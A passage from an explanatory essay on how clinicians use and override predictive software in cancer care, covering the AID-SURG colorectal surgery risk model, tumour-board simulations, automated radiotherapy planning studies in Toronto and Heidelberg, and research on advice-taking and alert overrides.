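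A surgeon who thinks the 33% estimate is worthless may still be unable to offer the operation without the authority to make an exception to the rule. Surgeons elsewhere have said they fear that risk models will lead hospitals to deny operations to high-risk patients, and insurers can use outputs similarly when deciding what to pay for. A safer rule would apply only to patients with enough matches to support the estimate, and a clinician would decide individually for everyone else.

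### When nobody knows that the patient is unusual

An override can help a patient the data do not fit, but only if the physician has a reason to doubt the output. If a screen shows "50% alive at two years" without the number of matches, it looks the same for a patient with 400 matches as for one with six. The second patient's physician knows about her mutation and kidney disease, but cannot tell whether the software found many patients with both, found a handful, or ignored both features and reported on people who had neither.

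The risk is greater if no physician is involved at that point. Cancer Commons' *Using Real World Outcomes from “People Like Me” to Guide Cancer Treatment* (2026) interviews Robert Palmer about PotentiaMetrics, a company that gives patients charts of how "people like me" fared on different treatments, with guidance from trained navigators. Palmer says one advantage of the charts is that they reach patients before they have chosen a treatment, whereas other services arrive too late. Early information can help patients prepare for a consultation, but a patient with a rare combination of problems may arrive already attached to a figure that her oncologist would have told her to ignore.

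Much of this is easy to fix. A dashboard can show the number of matches, the interval and any important feature that differs between the matches and the patient. Wang and colleagues call for both uncertainty estimates and human review. Software can also withhold a figure, much as the program of Qin and colleagues refers a case to a clinician when its internal models give conflicting results.

Declining to show an estimate when there are too few matches requires a cutoff, and the cutoff affects who gets an answer. By the formula above, a margin of 10 percentage points around 50% takes about 92 matches, while a margin of 15 takes about 39. A strict cutoff would spare more people a misleading number, but it would also exclude more people with rare conditions by showing them no estimate. Clinical trials offer them little either, since most patients outside trials have more illnesses and take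 more medicines than trial participants.

When only six patients match, it may be better to withhold the percentage and show their cases. A physician could check whether anyone had to stop a drug because of failing kidneys, or whether the three who died had the same treatment. This is weak evidence, but it may reveal a danger the physician had not considered. It is also much easier for a patient to understand how little anyone knows if she is told "Only six people like you are in our records, and three of them lived for two years" than if she is told "50%."

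A well-judged override helps only the patient being treated unless the hospital records why the physician departed from the usual treatment and how the patient fared. Without that record, the physician of the next person with that mutation and kidney disease will find the same six matches instead of seven, and will have to notice the problem again.

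## A surgical risk model in Danish and Norwegian tumour boards

The AID-SURG model predicts whether a patient will die within a year of planned, potentially curative surgery for colorectal cancer (cancer of the large bowel or rectum). Like a dashboard of similar patients, it uses the outcomes of past patients, but it also attaches a plan of care to each prediction. Surgeons at Zealand University Hospital in Denmark introduced it to decide how much preparation each patient needs before the operation. In 2026, researchers described how tumour boards at four hospitals new to such tools responded to it, including when they disagreed with it.

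### From a risk group to a plan of care

The model sorts patients by their predicted risk of dying within a year: under 1% (group A), 1 to 5% (B), 5 to 15% (C) and over 15% (D). Each group has its own package of care before, during and after surgery, which becomes more intensive as the risk rises. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, a copy of a follow-up trial's registration, describes the differences. Patients in A and B receive standard care and have an earlier operation. For those in C and D, surgery may wait two to four weeks while they exercise, improve their diet and are treated for anaemia, a shortage of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen in the blood.

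Doctors call this prehabilitation, and it can be hard work. In *Fit for Surgery*, a feasibility study at the same hospital, eight patients were asked to train three times a week for at least ten sessions.

Group D starts at 15%, the same threshold as the invented rule that denied surgery to the man with a 16% risk. AID-SURG would put him in group D and give him more preparation for his operation, which is a much kinder use of that threshold. Putting a patient in the wrong group should also do less harm than wrongly refusing surgery. A fit patient wrongly placed in group D would wait a few weeks and do exercises she did not need, and a frail patient wrongly placed in group B would have her operation less well prepared than she could have been. Some clinicians worried that group D might become a reason to refuse surgery, as under the invented rule.

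The follow-up trial uses a successor to AID-SURG. MedPath's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, an earlier copy of the registration, explains how the developers chose the new model's inputs. They started with about 15,000 variables from Danish health records and reduced them to about 100, then 40, then 12, partly by asking what a surgeon could enter by hand. The registration names nine likely inputs: two scores of general fitness and seven blood tests, including haemoglobin. These describe how ill a patient is, but don't cover why the patient is ill or what the patient wants.

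*Prediction of 30-day, 90-day, and 1-year mortality after colorectal cancer surgery* describes a related model built from the records of 57,521 Danish patients. The model scored 0.861 for ranking people by their risk of death within a year, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the brain-tumour models. That is a good score, but AID-SURG may do better or worse.

### Fewer complications, for reasons that are hard to separate

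Rosen and colleagues published the results of the model's clinical introduction in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) summarises the design. Rosen's team developed the model with registry data from 18,403 patients, tested its predictions on 806 others, and then used it to plan the care of 194. The researchers compared these 194 with a group who had received standard care.

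| | Standard care | Care planned with AID-SURG |
|---|---|---|
| Severe complications | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Medical complications | 37.3% | 23.7% |

About 37 of the 194 patients had a severe complication, compared with 54 expected at the standard-care rate. About 46 had a medical complication, compared with an expected 72. Readmissions fell by 35%, and the most seriously ill patients seemed to benefit most, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025). The model guided the care of only these 194 patients, though the university also counts the other 806 when it describes the tool as tested on 1,000 patients.

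These are large improvements, and an oncologist quoted in Ugeskrift for Læger's *Kunstig intelligens til at forudsige komplikationer efter kræftkirurgi* welcomed the study because so few predictive models reach daily practice. But the hospital introduced the model and the packages of care together. Giving frail patients exercise, better food and treatment for anaemia might have produced the whole improvement, and an experienced surgeon might have picked out the same patients without software. Nikitaras and colleagues and another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, both make this criticism. The study also compared patients treated before and after the change rather than randomly chosen groups, so other differences between the patients could have contributed.

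This uncertainty makes it hard to tell how risky it is to override the model. If the packages produced most of the benefit, a surgeon who moves a patient from C to B on her own judgement may do little harm, but if the model identifies frail patients better than surgeons do, the same decision could lead to a complication.

The planned follow-up trial should help to settle this. It will randomise 1,200 patients at seven Danish hospitals to two arms. The successor model will suggest the risk group in one arm, and a surgeon will choose it unaided in the other. Both arms will use the same four packages, so any difference in results should come from how the patients were sorted.

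The trial's aim has changed, however. The main hypothesis in the earlier registration was that patients would do better with the model, while in the later one it is that care will cost less without patients doing worse. The later trial is large enough to detect a saving of about $95 per patient, whereas the University of Copenhagen put the saving from the original programme at about 18,000 Danish kroner, or well over $2,000. The first figure is for a comparison of two ways of sorting patients, and the second is for a comparison of the whole programme with ordinary care. Still, the gap suggests that the researchers expect the model to contribute only a small part of the total saving. According to the later registration, the original programme halved medical complications, but the published reduction was a little over a third.

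### How often the boards disagreed with the model

AID-SURG's clinical results came from planning care around operations, not from tumour board discussions. Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026), in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, tested it in simulated tumour board meetings, held in the boards' usual rooms. They recruited 28 clinicians from four centres, 19 of them colorectal surgeons. The cases were 24 real patients who had had surgery at another hospital at least a year earlier.

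The boards saw the cases in four formats:

- the usual referral note;
- the note with AID-SURG's risk group;
- an application called MDT+, which always shows each piece of information in the same place;
- MDT+ with the risk group.

Each board held one meeting in each format, with a different six patients at each meeting. All four boards therefore considered all 24 patients, making 96 decisions in total. For each patient, the board chose a risk group and proposed a treatment.

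The tally below covers the 48 published decisions made with the model. It excludes the 48 made without it, because a board can override only a prediction it has seen.

| Model's risk group | Decisions | Board chose a lower group | Board chose a higher group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (under 1%) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B (1–5%) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| C (5–15%) | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| D (over 15%) | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 8 | 4 |

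The boards departed from the model in 12 of the 48 decisions (25%). Half of those departures moved a patient from group D, the highest risk group, to a lower one. Boards could disagree with a group D assignment only in this direction, but they did so quite often, in 6 of 16 cases. Each of these six decisions would have given the patient somewhat less preparation than was specified for group D.

With only 12 overrides in 48 decisions, the true override rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 15% and 39%, even if the decisions had been independent. They were not, because the same four boards made 12 decisions each, and one board made five of the 12 overrides.

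The boards' risk groups differed from the model's in 7 of 48 decisions when the model was hidden, compared with 12 when the boards could see it. Seeing the model therefore did not bring the boards closer to it, as copying its answer would have, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Bräuner and colleagues did not record what a board would have chosen just before it saw the model's group, so a board that agreed with the model may have held that view already or may have deferred to it.

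The clinicians and the model produced a similar spread of risk groups overall, but this does not show that they agreed on individual patients. If a board moves one patient from group C to D and another from D to C, the totals stay the same while both patients get different care. The published percentages for the clinicians also do not quite match the paper's own list of decisions.

The paper does not show whether the boards or the model were right in the 12 disputed decisions. At least a year had passed since every patient's operation, so the researchers could have checked who was still alive, but they do not report this. Survival among so few patients would have been weak evidence. A patient with a 20% risk of dying will usually survive, so her survival would not show that a board was right to put her in a lower-risk group.

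### "But she is bleeding!"

One patient in the simulations had a tumour in the caecum, where the large bowel begins. The tumour bled continuously, so her haemoglobin was low and she kept needing transfusions. She also had several other illnesses and coped poorly with daily activities. All this put her in group D.

Many board members began to debate whether she should have an operation at all. One surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" The rest of the team had been treating her anaemia as a reason to hesitate, but the tumour was causing it, and removing the tumour would stop the bleeding. Most of them changed their view and began to consider how surgery might improve both her quality of life and her chance of survival. In a later interview, colleagues asked what the team would be waiting for, since her haemoglobin was 4.3 mmol/L even after a transfusion (about 6.9 g/dL, when anything below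 12 usually counts as anaemia in a woman).

AID-SURG could not account for the surgeon's argument. It counts anaemia and poor function as separate risk factors because past patients with either were more likely to die after surgery. Many of those patients would have been weak because of conditions such as heart disease, which a bowel operation would not treat. In her case, bleeding from the tumour caused the anaemia, which probably caused much of the weakness, so the operation would treat the conditions that raised her predicted risk. The successor model's registration accordingly warns users not to interpret its inputs as causes.

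Like the glioblastoma survival model, AID-SURG cannot compare a patient's chances with and without surgery, and a woman who is losing blood every day may have a poor outlook if surgeons leave the tumour in place. The board could therefore have accepted that she belonged in group D and still have operated. The surgeon rejected the inference from "high risk" to "perhaps no surgery", which was not part of the model's output. According to the registration, the successor model is not meant for deciding whether to operate.

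Another problem for her is that group D's package of care can postpone surgery by two to four weeks. The registration cites evidence that delays of up to seven weeks do not shorten survival for patients whose cancer has not spread to distant organs. That evidence describes patients in general, but waiting is dangerous for someone who needs repeated transfusions. The best plan might be to operate soon and keep the extra care that group D offers after the operation.

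It is unclear whether this was an override. The colleagues placed the episode in "the first simulation", and the board saw no prediction in the first format. Yet they also mentioned the model when they recalled the episode, and Bräuner and colleagues present the case as an example of what the model misses. If the board had not seen the model's output, then experienced clinicians made the same mistake on their own, by adding up her risk factors without asking where they came from. The discussion was saved because somebody was willing to contradict the others, and a board needs such a person whether or not it uses software.

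One participant wanted the model to show what was driving each patient's risk, so that clinicians could separate factors they might change, such as anaemia or low weight, from those they could not, such as age. This would probably have helped by drawing attention to her haemoglobin. But a clinician would still have had to connect the low haemoglobin to the tumour, and could just as easily have responded with iron tablets and a month's delay.

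### The fear of undertreatment

Several clinicians worried that patients in group D would lose operations they would previously have been offered. One expected "surgical undertreatment" because colleagues would worry too much about the predicted risk. Another doubted that the team would stay critical of a system it used every day. Excessive worry and over-reliance could gradually turn a model intended to improve preparation into one that determines who has surgery.

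The simulated decisions show no clear sign of this, though they include only eight patients the model placed in group D. For one of them, a board that could see the prediction proposed either a limited, palliative operation or transfusions. The other three boards still planned to remove the affected bowel, though one would give immunotherapy first and operate only if surgery was still needed. For another patient, a board without the model proposed palliative care, while both boards that could see "group D" kept surgery as an option.

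Clinicians can also be more pessimistic than the model, although people who defend overriding often assume that a physician will correct a prediction that is too pessimistic. One board moved two patients up from AID-SURG's group C to group D and proposed discussing with each of them whether to choose surgery or palliative care. The other three boards planned surgery for both. The more cautious board may have noticed something the others missed, and asking the patients was a sensible response to doubt.

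### Freedom for oneself, consistency for colleagues

Twelve of the clinicians, ten surgeons and two oncologists, gave interviews after the last meeting. They repeatedly insisted on being able to depart from the model without repercussions. One wanted to be free to ask whether a patient classed as C was really "something completely different". Many already felt in control of the plan whatever the model suggested.

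Still, they agreed that the tools' main advantage was standardisation, and they were relieved that a patient's treatment would depend less on who happened to attend the meeting. One said that decisions could be completely different depending on who was there. Another could name the colleagues who prescribed too much prehabilitation and those who prescribed too little, and added that nobody could throw these colleagues out of the meeting.

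Surgeons can more easily support both standardisation and the right to override if they believe the problem lies with other people. Many of the surgeons thought they were close to the model and their colleagues were further away, though they can't all have been right. A surgeon who thinks this way will expect standardisation to restrain the others and will value the right to override for the rare case where she knows better. Her colleagues expect the same, and if each of them overrides the model freely, treatment will again depend on which surgeons attend the meeting.

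The clinicians wanted standardisation mainly in prehabilitation, where they felt less knowledgeable and where Denmark's national guideline is rather vague. Boards did not usually discuss prehabilitation, so patients got it only if their own surgeon was interested. A default package for each risk group would fix that, and surgeons could still make their own decisions about the operation, where they have the expertise and the stakes are higher.

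Clinicians may not keep to this limit in practice. One participant looked forward to using a patient's risk group when discussing whether to operate at all, a use that the successor's registration rules out. The same participant thought it would also help motivate sick patients to exercise.

Even when boards agreed about risk, they did not always propose the same treatment. The model and all four boards put the same four patients in group C. For two of those patients, two centres proposed removing the right side of the bowel, while the other two proposed immunotherapy. Each centre made the same choice with and without the model, so the choice probably reflected the hospital's habits. No version of AID-SURG would have flagged that patients with the same disease would be treated differently at different centres.

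The boards' complaint also arises in breast cancer. Kočo, Siebers and colleagues (2024), in *The Facilitators and Barriers of the Implementation of a Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 24 members of Dutch breast-cancer boards, four of whom said that finding a suitable clinical trial for a patient depended on who attended. Six liked the idea of personalised suggestions as a check on advice the clinicians had already formulated. This order has a clear advantage over showing the prediction first, because a team that has already settled on a plan will notice when the software's suggestion differs. One member objected that software could not support decisions about exceptional cases.

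How free surgeons feel to disagree with the model will also depend on what happens afterwards. In the follow-up trial, a surgeon may always overrule the model's risk group but must record this in the application, the patient's health record and the trial's files. Such records let other doctors learn from an override, but they could also make following the model feel safer. If a patient dies after an override, there is a record that her surgeon departed from the prediction, whereas nothing in the file stands out if she dies after the surgeon accepted a bad prediction. Asking surgeons for their own estimate in every case, before they see the model's, would treat both decisions alike.

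The enthusiasm in these interviews should be discounted somewhat. Of the 24 clinicians who completed questionnaires, 67% preferred MDT+ with the model to either tool alone, but Bräuner and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians most interested in the tools were the most likely to take part and give feedback. Participants also gave their opinions to an interviewer who had run the training and the simulations. Bräuner and colleagues declare that one of them, Ismail Gögenur, founded and holds shares in the company that sells MDT+. The clinicians' doubts are perhaps more convincing because they raised them in a setting that favoured the tools.

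### Who is responsible, and who tells the patient

If a surgeon may always overrule the model, she seems responsible when she follows it. Ancillotti, Grauman and colleagues (2025) asked ten physicians from six European countries about this in *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*. All ten also did research, and most of their answers concerned future or hypothetical tools.

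Most interviewees agreed that responsibility stays with the doctor and the team. A Dutch physician argued that doctors must check whether a tool is good enough and cannot leave this to the company that supplies it, "because they are not the doctor". This rule is clear but demanding, since a surgeon can check that the haemoglobin value is correct and the predicted risk seems reasonable, but can't personally verify a model that its developers trained on 18,403 patients. Another view in the interviews was that developers, and those who recommend or impose a tool, might share the responsibility, which seems fairer when a hospital has made the tool part of its routine.

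A French physician raised a different problem, that doctors would find it very hard to feel as responsible as they do today once a "bot" was involved in the decision. A doctor who is formally fully accountable for a decision may still feel that the software made it. She may then look less carefully, as the Danish and Norwegian clinicians feared would happen over time.

The physicians were less sure how much to explain. They generally thought they should adapt their explanations to the patient, since some people want every detail and others want the doctor to tell them what to do. Yet some did not discuss algorithms with patients at all, even when they used AI to read scans. One thought a doctor needed to mention AI only when it changed her thinking and could lead to a potentially harmful decision she would not otherwise have made.

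By that standard, a surgeon should tell a patient that her operation was moved back by a month because the model put her in group D. But the rule relies on doctors knowing when software has influenced them. The Hackensack physicians who changed their answers after seeing Watson's advice had a record of their first choice. A board that sees the risk group at the start of the discussion has no such record, and may believe it would have reached the same decision without it. The rule also leaves out patients who would want to know whether or not the software influenced the decision, as those who spoke to Hildebrand and colleagues did.

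### The holiday home in Provence

Neither study collected patients' views. The simulations used only the case files of 24 patients. Seven of the 96 treatment proposals mention talking to the patient before settling the plan. Three of the seven were among the four proposals for a patient in group D whose surgery was to depend on her view of the risks. Those who made the other proposals may have assumed that such a conversation would follow, as it normally does.

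Some clinicians wanted to keep such personal matters out of the meeting. They thought a structured presentation would remove emotion from the discussion. One said emotion was important with patients but "just noise" at the meeting. Another mocked colleagues who argue that a case is sad because the patient has a holiday home in Provence. A third replied that these colleagues end up promising him something they may not be able to deliver.

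They have a point that it would be unfair for a board to try harder for a man because he has a house in France or a surgeon who describes him warmly. But the house could also affect which treatment he would choose. If he wants above all to spend the coming summer there, he may prefer not to lose a month to preparation and several more to recovery, even if an operation gives him the best chance of living for years. A board that disregards the house will not know this when it recommends treatment, and his surgeon may then present surgery as the team's settled view.

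AID-SURG would not account for this either. The model predicts whether a patient will be alive after a year, and Bräuner and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out quality of life. Two operations can have the same one-year survival even if only one leaves the patient with a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. The researchers suggest that future versions might include outcomes that patients report themselves. The man in Provence could then learn how people usually feel a year after each operation, but he would still have to tell the board about his summer.

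## Radiotherapy planning: what physicians do with the freedom to override

Patients who want a physician to check the software usually assume that this improves the decision. The tumour-board simulations could not test this assumption, because nobody established whether the boards or the model had been right. Radiotherapy offers a better test. Every patient needs a plan that sets how much radiation reaches the tumour and how much reaches nearby healthy organs. Software and a person can each produce a plan for the same patient, and researchers can record which one the physician picks.

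### When overriding helps

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 90 of them are right. A physician who overrides some of them gains a right decision for each error she corrects and loses one for each good recommendation she spoils:

right decisions = 90 + errors corrected − right answers spoiled

| Invented physician | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right decisions |
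|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides at random | 20 | 2 | 18 | 74 |
| Overrides often, with skill | 20 | 8 | 12 | 86 |
| Overrides selectively | 10 | 8 | 2 | 96 |

The physician who gets 86 right is good at her job. She corrects eight of the ten errors and leaves 78 of the 90 good recommendations alone. Her patients would still have done better if she had accepted everything, because she spoils 12 good recommendations while correcting eight bad ones. Good recommendations outnumber bad ones nine to one, so spoiling even a small share of them can outweigh the benefit of correcting most of the errors. The selective physician corrects just as many errors but changes fewer good recommendations.

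Overriding therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are right, which gets harder as the software improves. If the software were right only 70 times in 100, the physician who overrides often would correct 24 of the 30 errors and wrongly override about nine correct recommendations. She would get about 85 right, 15 more than the software alone.

To outperform good software, a physician must have information the software lacks and recognise when it matters. The surgeon who saw that a bleeding tumour was causing his patient's anaemia did both.

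The sum also gives every mistake equal weight. If each of the eight errors would have killed a patient and each of the 12 spoiled answers caused an extra week of nausea, patients should prefer the physician who overrides often. And it assumes that a physician who rejects bad advice then chooses the right treatment, but she may choose another wrong one.

### Prostate plans in Toronto

In 2021, Chris McIntosh, Thomas Purdie and colleagues at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of prostate radiotherapy plans made by software and by people. *AI Outperforms Humans in Creating Cancer Treatments* (2021), from the University of Toronto's Temerty Faculty of Medicine, explains the method. The team trained the software on the plans of 99 past patients. For each new patient, it found the past patients with the most similar scans and used their plans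 to create a new one. A radiation therapist made a second plan in the usual way.

Oncologists rated both plans and chose one without being told which was which. The first 50 patients had already finished treatment, so the choice could not affect their care. The next 50 were about to start, and each would get the plan his oncologist chose. The table combines figures from Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* with one row from UroToday's *ASTRO 2022*, which reports a talk by Alejandro Berlin, an oncologist on the team.

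| | Treatment already over | Treatment about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan chosen | 83% | 61% |
| Machine plan chosen when it was the better plan (UroToday) | 92% | 71% |

Oncologists chose the machine's plan much less often once real treatment depended on it. Hospital Healthcare reports that the rate fell from 83% to 61%, with a p-value of 0.02, which means a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 50 if nothing had changed. The software seems to have performed about as well in both phases. McIntosh and colleagues, quoted by Ridley, conclude that the main cause was a change in physicians' "perception and preference".

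Purdie told Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. McIntosh gave Gormely (2021) a slightly different explanation in *Machine learning model creates treatment plans for patients with prostate cancer*. He said clinicians became more hesitant when lives were at stake, and that some scepticism helped keep patients safe.

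The oncologists did not know which plan came from the software, although news reports presented the result as distrust of AI. When the team asked them to guess, Berlin reported, they tended to attribute the plan they had chosen to a human, even when the software had produced it and it was the better of the two. Some who chose the software's plan may therefore have believed they were rejecting it.

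The second group of oncologists may also have known more about the patients. Hospital Healthcare describes those judging the plans as reviewers in the first phase and as the treating physician in the second. A treating physician might know that a man already has bowel trouble and choose the plan that spares his rectum, even if the other plan looks better on paper. The patients also differed between phases, as did some of the oncologists, who numbered seven in the first phase and nine in the second. The overall percentages are not enough to distinguish the effect of nervousness from the effect of knowledge.

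Berlin's figures allow a rough version of the sum above. He said the machine's plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases. Out of 100 patients, the oncologists in the simulation would have picked the better machine plan for about 74 and kept the human plan for about 10 of the other 20, making roughly 84 good choices. With real patients, the figures were about 57 and 16, or 73 good choices. Always using the machine's plan would have given 80. On these numbers, the physicians chose better than the software alone in the simulation, where no patient's care was at stake, but worse with real patients.

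That conclusion depends on how the team decided which plan was better, and UroToday's account doesn't explain this. A comparison of radiation doses alone would leave out whatever the treating physician knew about the patient. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch Laboratories, which sells planning software and licensed their technology. Most of the rejected machine plans were probably close in quality to the human ones, so a "wrong" choice may have done the patient little harm.

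### What followed

The reluctance in Toronto seems to have faded. By Berlin's 2022 talk, the hospital had used the software for more than 100 further patients, and physicians had chosen a machine-made plan for about 80% of them. According to Temerty Medicine, building the software took about six months, while getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. The team kept consulting the oncologists and showed them how the machine's plans were performing. Such feedback could make physicians better at judging when to override the software, or just more used to accepting its plans.

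Automated planning has since spread to cancers that are harder to plan for. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* describes three years of use for head and neck cancer at one institution, including 1,000 consecutive patients. The automated plans gave less radiation to several healthy organs, and physicians preferred them in most comparisons made before the hospital adopted the method.

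A newer test in Heidelberg had the opposite result. Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, used RaySearch software to outline the target as well as to plan the dose. They compared its output with the usual plan for 22 men the hospital treated in 2024. Oncologists who did not know which plan was which preferred the usual one for 11 men and the automated one for four, judged the two equivalent for six, and rejected both for one.

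The oncologists still found 19 of the 22 automated plans acceptable. They preferred the usual plans mainly because the software drew smaller targets (a median of 54 cubic centimetres against 68) and in some cases protected the rectum less well. The software worked only from a planning CT scan, while the staff who made the usual plans also had an MRI scan for ten of the men and a more specialised scan for five.

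So the Heidelberg physicians had a better reason than familiarity to prefer the human plan. But Neugebauer and colleagues warn against assuming that a smaller target is worse, since oncologists themselves differ in how they draw the prostate. Part of the tumour may get too little radiation if the target is too small, and healthy tissue gets unnecessary radiation if it is too large. The oncologists' preferences do not show which of these happened.

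### Changing the dose after seeing the advice

The Toronto oncologists chose between finished plans. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to an ordinary recommendation, using ARCliDS, software that advises whether to raise or lower the radiation dose partway through treatment. Nine clinicians set doses for eight past patients with lung cancer, and eight clinicians did so for nine past patients with liver cancer, for a total of 144 decisions.

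For each patient, the clinician studied the scans and the treatment so far and chose a dose for the remaining sessions. The software then displayed its recommended dose, along with a graph of the estimated chances of controlling the tumour and of causing a complication at each possible dose. The clinician then chose again, but could not change the first answer. The first answer therefore recorded the clinician's unaided judgement, which the tumour-board simulations did not record.

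Clinicians changed 41 of the 72 lung decisions (57%) and 34 of the 72 liver decisions (47%). These are not override rates, because most of the changes moved the dose towards the software's recommendation. Clinicians tended to change the dose more when they had started further from the recommendation. But they did not follow it mechanically, and some used the graph to find their own dose.

Two of the nine lung clinicians did not change any doses. One wrote that several major trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose, so "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". The other kept every dose the same despite giving the advice the top trust rating for every patient, which suggests that physicians' stated trust in a tool is a poor predictor of how they will use it.

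Physicians can also account for harms that a model leaves out. The lung model predicted only one complication, inflammation of the lungs. But before seeing its advice, the lung clinicians most often mentioned protecting healthy organs, especially the oesophagus, which could be a reason to keep the dose down.

The liver cases are more worrying. Treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 patients in the data, so the model had only four failures to learn from. It predicted a high chance of control for everyone, and that chance hardly changed between the lowest and highest doses. The clinician who had dismissed the lung advice noticed this and wrote that leaving out the last two sessions should be an option. The same clinician cut one patient's dose per session from 7 gray (the unit of radiation dose) to 4, close to the 4.2 the software had recommended.

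That may have been the right dose. But the graph could look flat either because the dose made little difference or because the training data contained too few failures for the model to learn what a low dose does. Niraula and colleagues compare this to a known bias in which a model learns less well about under-represented cases. Nothing about the patient would have alerted the physician to the problem. To override for the right reason, the physician would have needed to know how few failures were in the training data.

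It is unclear whether seeing the advice improved the decisions. The researchers scored each dose by multiplying the estimated chance of controlling the tumour by the chance of avoiding a complication. The average score of the changed decisions rose by 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates came from the same software that gave the advice, so even a large rise would have been weak evidence of improvement.

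The score also makes an implicit value judgment about how to weigh control against complications. A dose with a 70% chance of control and a 20% chance of complications scores 0.56, and so does one with an 80% chance of control and a 30% chance of complications, though a patient could easily prefer one to the other.

Niraula and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, but their study was poorly suited to detecting it. They drew the patients from the data they had used to train the software, so its advice was probably better than it would be for new patients. They also did not deliberately include any bad recommendations. A skin-cancer study that they cite found that faulty AI advice could mislead clinicians at every level of experience.

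### How much weight doctors give to an algorithm

Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, measured the pull of advice more exactly. They gave 157 British general practitioners descriptions of 20 invented patients with possible bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk, saw the estimate of an established risk calculator, and could then revise their own. The researchers calculated

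weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − algorithm's estimate)

A GP who first estimates 10%, sees the algorithm's 30% and moves to 20% has given the algorithm a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting its figure. The average weight was 0.54, but GPs seldom settled near the midpoint between their own estimate and the algorithm's. They ignored the algorithm in 29% of responses and adopted its figure in 27%, and only 12% of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

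Ignoring some advice and adopting the rest would be a good strategy for a doctor who could tell good advice from bad. But the GPs had little information about the patient that the calculator lacked, because Pálfi and colleagues had limited the medical details in the descriptions to factors it could use. The GPs changed their estimates less when they were more certain of their first one, which helps only if those first estimates were also more accurate. Telling half of the GPs how the calculator worked and how well it had performed made no clear difference.

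### Why an override does not prove the tool wrong

In *Evaluation of deep learning-based automated radiotherapy planning for early-stage lung cancer*, two radiation oncologists compared automated and manual plans for 16 cases. They considered all the automated plans usable, but they made opposite choices in four cases, and in a fifth, one saw a tie while the other preferred the manual plan. A physician's rejection of an automated plan therefore does not prove that the plan is inferior.

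Doctors also override for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice, as some of Watson's users did when a patient could not pay for the drug. The largest body of evidence concerns alerts that warn doctors about a drug they are prescribing. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers who checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

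A common reason for overriding was that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, which the software may not know. But an override can also be a reflex after dozens of pointless warnings. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides. Drug alerts are much cruder than radiotherapy plans, so these override rates don't show how often oncologists override treatment software.

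### A proposal to learn from overrides

In *Learning from Disagreement* (April 2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues proposed using overrides to train the software. They cite the same range of 46% to 96% and argue that developers have been wrong to treat it only as a failure rate. They are affiliated with a company, Altitude, and based the proposal on a live deployment in chronic care, so they may have a commercial interest in it. The proposal concerns conditions such as heart failure rather than cancer, and they have not yet published results showing that it works.

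Under the proposal, software would record its recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, what the clinician did instead, and how the patient fared. The software would then estimate which of five kinds of override had occurred.

| Kind of override | Reason | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something missing from the record | The information the software collects |
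| Judgement | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The recommendation |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time or staff | Nothing |
| Protocol | A rule of the institution takes precedence | The software's knowledge of local rules |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act on it | The support the clinician gets |

The distinction matters because software that treated every override as a correction would also learn from mistaken ones. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a good treatment because they have never started a patient on it. If the software counted every clinician equally, it would learn to stop recommending the treatment. Singh and colleagues would give more weight to capable clinicians. If each clinician's weight is 0.1 plus a capability score, 35 clinicians who score 0.2 have a combined weight of 10.5, while the other 15, who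 score 0.9, have a combined weight of 15, so the software would keep recommending the treatment.

It is hard to decide which clinicians are capable. The software would estimate this partly from how well its own model predicts a clinician's choices, so someone who often disagrees with it for good reasons could get a low score. The surgeon who spoke up about the bleeding patient might look less capable than colleagues who added up the patient's risk factors. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular and would check the trained model against patients' outcomes. They also warn that nobody can override a recommendation the software has stopped making, so a mistaken omission may go unnoticed.

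Checking decisions against outcomes would take longer in cancer care. The proposal relies on clinicians who make hundreds of decisions a week and on results that arrive within about 30 to 90 days, such as lower blood pressure. An oncologist makes far fewer comparable decisions, and a cancer may take years to return. The proposal also has no separate category for what the patient wants. A man's wish to avoid incontinence would probably be recorded as context, but software could then learn to predict the same wish for other men.

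### Following the patients

The radiotherapy results above cover physicians' choices but not patients' outcomes, so they do not show whether men whose oncologists turned down a better-rated machine plan had more side effects or more recurrences. In the study by Niraula and colleagues, clinicians set doses for patients whose treatment was already over, so their decisions could not affect those patients.

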